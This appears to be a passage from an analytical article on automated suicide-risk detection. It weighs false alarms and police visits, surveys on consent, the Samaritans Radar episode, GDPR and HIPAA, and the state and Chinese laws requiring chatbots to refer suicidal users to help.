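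A rough calculation suggests that police visits based on weak evidence could cause more deaths than they prevent. On an ordinary social network, about 0.3% of the invented classifier's flags would identify someone who attempted suicide within the year, and there are roughly 25 attempts for each death. Even if visits prevented every one of those deaths, it would take more than 8,000 visits to save one life. In Pennsylvania, there was an estimated one additional death for every 100 or so borderline admissions. If the same rate applied to these visits, they would cause more deaths than they prevented once more than about one in 80 led to such an admission. In Polk County, one in seven alerts led to an involuntary examination, though not every examination ends in admission.

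Human review changes the result considerably. In the same example, after moderators had removed most of the false alarms, 28% of the remaining posts expressed suicidal thoughts. If one in six of the people who wrote those posts attempted suicide within the year, that would be about 4.7% of everyone visited. It would then take about 540 visits to save one life, and the visits could do more good than harm as long as fewer than about one in five ended in a borderline admission. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that every visit works and count only deaths, not lost jobs, frightened families or people who stop asking for help.

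An attempt in progress is different because the danger is immediate and there is little doubt about it. Two people had already called the police about the man in Rock Hill, but neither could say where he was. Facebook could give officers his phone's location.

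## Consent, public attitudes and the law

In several small surveys, most people accepted the idea of software that looks for suicide risk, but many feared mistaken alerts. The surveys included only people who agreed to take part, so they reveal little about how people feel when software flags them without asking. The British charity Samaritans had to suspend a scanning app nine days after its launch, largely because the app monitored people without their consent. Laws in some American states and in China now require companies to respond when users of certain chatbots appear suicidal. In China, the company must also contact someone the user knows.

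### What people say about scanning

In *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think*, 43 young people and 22 professionals rated proposals for social media companies. Of the young people, 67% agreed that companies should use AI to identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm, as did 64% of the professionals. Slightly more (74% and 73%) agreed that companies should use AI to send those users helpful information and links.

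The young people were more divided when the survey put the question the other way round, with 37% agreeing and 37% disagreeing that companies should avoid detecting risk and intervening with AI because it is unethical. At least two of the 43 must have agreed both that companies should identify users at risk and that it would be unethical to do so, so a single percentage from such a survey can make opinion look more settled than it is.

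*Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* asked 59 people who had attempted suicide about detecting risk from internet searches. While 68% thought it could be useful, more raised concerns about accuracy (58%) than about privacy (32%). One participant had no objection if it was done properly, but added, "I wouldn’t want the SWAT team to show up at my door".

*Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* found less support for analysing Facebook posts to detect depression and target advertising. Respondents agreed that this might reach people who struggle to seek help, but did not think the benefits outweighed the risk to privacy. Some of their discomfort may have been about advertising rather than detection. They were also less comfortable with a person analysing their posts than a computer. This is a problem for designers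 of such systems because human review is the main way to remove the false alarms that people fear.

### Which phone data patients would share

Psychiatric patients are divided over phone monitoring, and their willingness to share data depends on the kind of data. *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data* asked 201 outpatients with a working smartphone what they would be comfortable sharing with researchers.

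| Data | Share of patients willing |
|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | 61% |
| Distance travelled | 56% |
| Number of texts sent | 52% |
| Time spent at home | 50% |
| Furthest distance from home | 46% |
| Length of texts received | 41% |

Two-thirds of those who answered a further question would share the same data with their therapist. The figures for texts cover only their number and length, which is much less than studies collect when they record what people type or see on their screens. Half of the patients would not even share how long they spent at home, the location measure that Auerbach and colleagues linked to suicidal events.

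People's survey answers about sharing data can differ from what they actually share with an app. Büscher and colleagues describe a study of 70 people recruited online, in which 44% shared their text messages but only 20% shared their location. In another study, 21 of 33 students shared their location and 10 shared call and text logs. But only those 33, out of 302 students, had chosen to use the phone app, and the researchers did not ask the others for phone data. Because the two studies' results differ on which data people are least willing to share, a clinic would have to ask its own patients.

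### How suicidal Weibo users wanted to be addressed

In *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied how a stranger should write to someone whose posts seem suicidal. They first held group interviews with 17 people who had reported suicidal thoughts. All 17 said they would be wary of a private message from someone they did not know. They found the name of the research team's account, Psychological Map, unclear. They wanted a short message that explained its purpose, protected their privacy and gave the phone numbers of crisis centres.

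The researchers then studied comments under the last Weibo post of a blogger who had died by suicide. Six psychology students read 65,352 of them and judged 8,833 to express suicidal thoughts. The team invited the 4,222 people who wrote them to fill in a questionnaire, and 725 completed it. Their average age was 21, 88% were women, and about half had attempted suicide. Of the 725, 79% were not opposed to online suicide intervention.

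Of the respondents, 37% wanted the sender to say who they were before expressing concern, 20% wanted the concern first, and the rest had no preference or did not answer. A quarter of the men and 16% of the women chose an introduction in which software, rather than people, had noticed their low mood. More than half wanted practical suggestions for coping with a crisis, and a similar share wanted a psychological test with feedback.

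Tan and colleagues interpret several differences between men and women as signs that men value privacy more. This is speculative, because only 87 respondents were men and none of the ten questions about message design concerned privacy. The preference for knowing the sender has better support, from both the interviews and the questionnaire.

Levy and colleagues report that staff at Safe Social Spaces in Oregon mention their programme only if asked. Some of the people who reply to them therefore confide in staff without knowing their role.

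### Why volunteers cannot answer for everyone

Tan and colleagues invited 4,222 people, of whom 570 said they were not opposed to online intervention, 155 answered but did not say this, and 3,497 did not answer. The share of the whole group who were not opposed could therefore be from 14% to 96%. In the later Weibo outreach programme, the 69% who rated contact acceptable were also a share of only those who chose to answer.

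These surveys leave out many of the people a scanning system affects, so a better response rate would not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues wrote only to people whose comments human readers had judged to be suicidal. On an ordinary social network, most of the people a classifier flagged would not be suicidal. The researchers in these studies did not ask such people how they would feel about a message, a call to their parents or a visit from the police.

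Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone who accepts "online suicide intervention" may be imagining a kind message, and might answer differently if asked about a police officer coming to their door.

Even if 79% of all users approved, their approval would not be permission from the other 21%. A hospital that found high acceptance among volunteers in a smartphone monitoring study would still have to ask each new patient for permission.

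### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs a British helpline for people in distress, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. It was a free add-on for Twitter that searched the posts of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases suggesting distress. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and guidance on how to offer support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's post. Radar did not tell the people whose posts it searched about the monitoring or ask for their consent.

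Within a day, Radar was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*. The number grew quickly because each subscriber added everyone they followed. If subscribers followed 300 people each, with no overlap, 3,000 subscribers would have added 900,000 accounts.

Many of the objections came from people who used Twitter to talk about their mental health. They feared that a bully or stalker could sign up and learn when a target was at their lowest, and that people would censor their own posts. The petition's creator, the technology writer Adrian Short, argued that letting people opt out was not enough because those who had never heard of Radar could not do so. Short also reported that some people had become less willing to call the charity's helpline. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, thought the charity had not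 properly assessed the app's effect on privacy, according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. It also deleted all the data.

Samaritans had argued that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, disagreed in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It held that the charity was responsible for the data, that some of the data probably concerned people's health, and that people would not expect a public post to trigger an email about their state of mind. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law.

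The ICO also cited press reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and questioned whether a system with so many errors could treat people fairly. Samaritans had tested the app on many people before the launch, but the testers were volunteers, most of them with some connection to the project, and their enthusiasm did not predict how everyone else would react.

The critics of Samaritans Radar were not a representative sample, so the episode does not show that most Twitter users opposed the app. The petition against it had 1,253 supporters, and the Information Commissioner's Office knew of no complaint showing that the app had harmed anyone during its nine days. But the objection that Samaritans should have asked people first does not depend on how many would have refused.

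### Rescue without permission

The case for scanning without consent starts from a duty to rescue. If a company can prevent a death with little burden on anyone, it seems wrong to let the person die because they never agreed to be scanned. In *Social Media Suicide Watch*, Prothro (2025) adds that American therapists may already break confidentiality when someone's safety is at risk, and that many bereaved families would gladly have accepted a temporary loss of privacy.

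This argument is strongest when somebody is streaming a suicide attempt. It is much weaker for an ordinary flag, because the person flagged is usually not in danger and the response may not help. Prothro also points out that patients usually know before they speak that a therapist may have to report a danger. The people Radar monitored had no such warning.

Supporters can also argue that a suicidal crisis impairs judgment. Because a crisis often passes within hours, someone who refuses help at midnight may be glad the next day to have received it. That could justify overriding a refusal during an emergency, but not a company's failure to ask its users beforehand, when most of them were well. Suicidal thoughts alone also do not show that a person cannot make decisions.

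The main argument against proactive flagging is that people should control who learns about their health. A woman who posts publicly that she cannot sleep has chosen to share that fact, but this does not mean she agreed to have software assess whether she is suicidal. If the software classifies her as probably suicidal, the company has created new information about her, which may be wrong and which she may never see or be able to correct.

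The objections to acting without a user's consent are much stronger when a company alerts other people than when it messages only the user. Showing someone a helpline number reveals nothing to anyone else, but a company that tells their mother or the police cannot take the information back.

### Asking in advance

Prothro proposes an app that would tell the user what it has detected, then offer to connect them with a helpline, the emergency services or a person of their choice. It could share information with a psychiatrist if the user had agreed beforehand. This avoids Radar's worst feature, which was that it alerted other people to a post but not the person who wrote it. But the software would still scan public posts without permission, and a person determined to die could dismiss the message. Prothro also wants studies to show that such an app reduces suicide attempts before anyone introduces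 it.

Asking people to opt in while they are well solves more of the consent problem but reaches fewer people. Suppose 1,000 users of a network are suicidal in a given month, 20% of them have opted in, and the classifier detects 85% of those. The classifier then finds 170 of the 1,000. If the people most at risk are half as likely to opt in, so that only 10% have done so, it finds 85.

Users may also change their minds about being scanned. Suppose Lena, the invented user from earlier, opts in during a good month and tries to switch the scanning off during a crisis. Stopping at once would remove the protection when she needs it, but refusing to stop would take away her control over her own data. A one-day delay, which she agreed to when she opted in, might be a reasonable compromise, since it would outlast most periods of acute suicidal thinking.

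Users can decide who is told about a flag if they can name a contact in advance, as adults can with OpenAI's Trusted Contact. But the choice can go out of date, for example when a contact becomes a hostile former partner, so companies should ask users to confirm it from time to time.

If companies required every new user to answer yes or no, more people would probably opt in, and those who said no would at least have made a choice.

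### Why Facebook left out the European Union

The most likely reason Facebook left the EU out of its November 2017 expansion is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect six months later.

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A prediction that somebody is suicidal is very probably health data, even if the original post never mentioned an illness. These are the exceptions most relevant to Facebook:

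- The person has given explicit consent. Accepting a network's general terms is not enough.
- The processing protects someone's vital interests, such as their life. But this applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone writing a post usually can.
- The person has clearly made the data public. That would not cover a post meant only for friends.

Samaritans had relied on a similar exception for public data under Britain's older law, and the ICO told the charity that it still had to treat people fairly. Under the GDPR, a network could still ask each user for explicit consent to suicide detection, but it could then monitor only those who agreed.

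### Why American health privacy law rarely applies

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most health care providers, to health insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them. It does not normally cover social networks or general chatbot companies. If a patient tells her psychiatrist that she wants to die, HIPAA protects the psychiatrist's notes, but it does not restrict what Facebook infers from a post saying the same thing or whom Facebook tells.

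HIPAA covers a hospital that monitors its own patients' phones, and usually the software company it hires. The same location record can therefore have strong legal protection in a hospital's monitoring programme and much less in an app the patient downloaded herself. Consumer protection and state privacy laws may still apply to the app.

### What chatbot laws require

American states have begun to regulate what chatbots do when a user appears suicidal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as those that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with the user. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

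A company may offer such a chatbot in California only if it has a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. It does not have to tell anyone else. Users who suffer harm from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. The data will not show how many users needed a referral or how many suicidal users the software missed.

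Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and all twelve laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by then, and the other nine follow in 2027. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison Chart*, 2026). Oregon's law also requires companies to do more if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

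New York has since passed a second law, which among other things bars chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

California also strengthened its rules for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Most of its requirements apply from 1 July 2027. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or both, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) instead describes alerting parents as mandatory when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

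The law also requires companies to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may receive an alert, and to tell them again when sending one. Companies do not have to alert a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception could protect a child with a violent father, but only if the company knows he is violent.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

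Companies must ask users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact at registration, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond in a calming way and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of self-harm or suicide, the company must provide assistance and promptly inform the guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but the final rules leave this out.

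| Rule | In force in early December 2026? | Response when a user appears suicidal | Must the company tell someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first companion law | Yes | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
| California, Adam's Law (children) | No, mostly from July 2027 | Refer the child; if the threat is imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct crisis line | Not if it offers the crisis line |
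| China, human-like AI services | Yes | Calm the user, encourage them to seek help, and step in if life is at risk | Yes, if life is at risk |

These rules apply to conversations with chatbots, not to software that scans social media posts. A company cannot refer suicidal users to help without looking for signs of suicidal thinking, so anyone who uses a covered chatbot has to accept some form of detection.

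The Chinese rules are similar to asking users to name a contact in advance, except that users cannot decline. A user who fears their family could name a friend or give a false number. The rules do not specify how a company should check the number or what to do if nobody answers.
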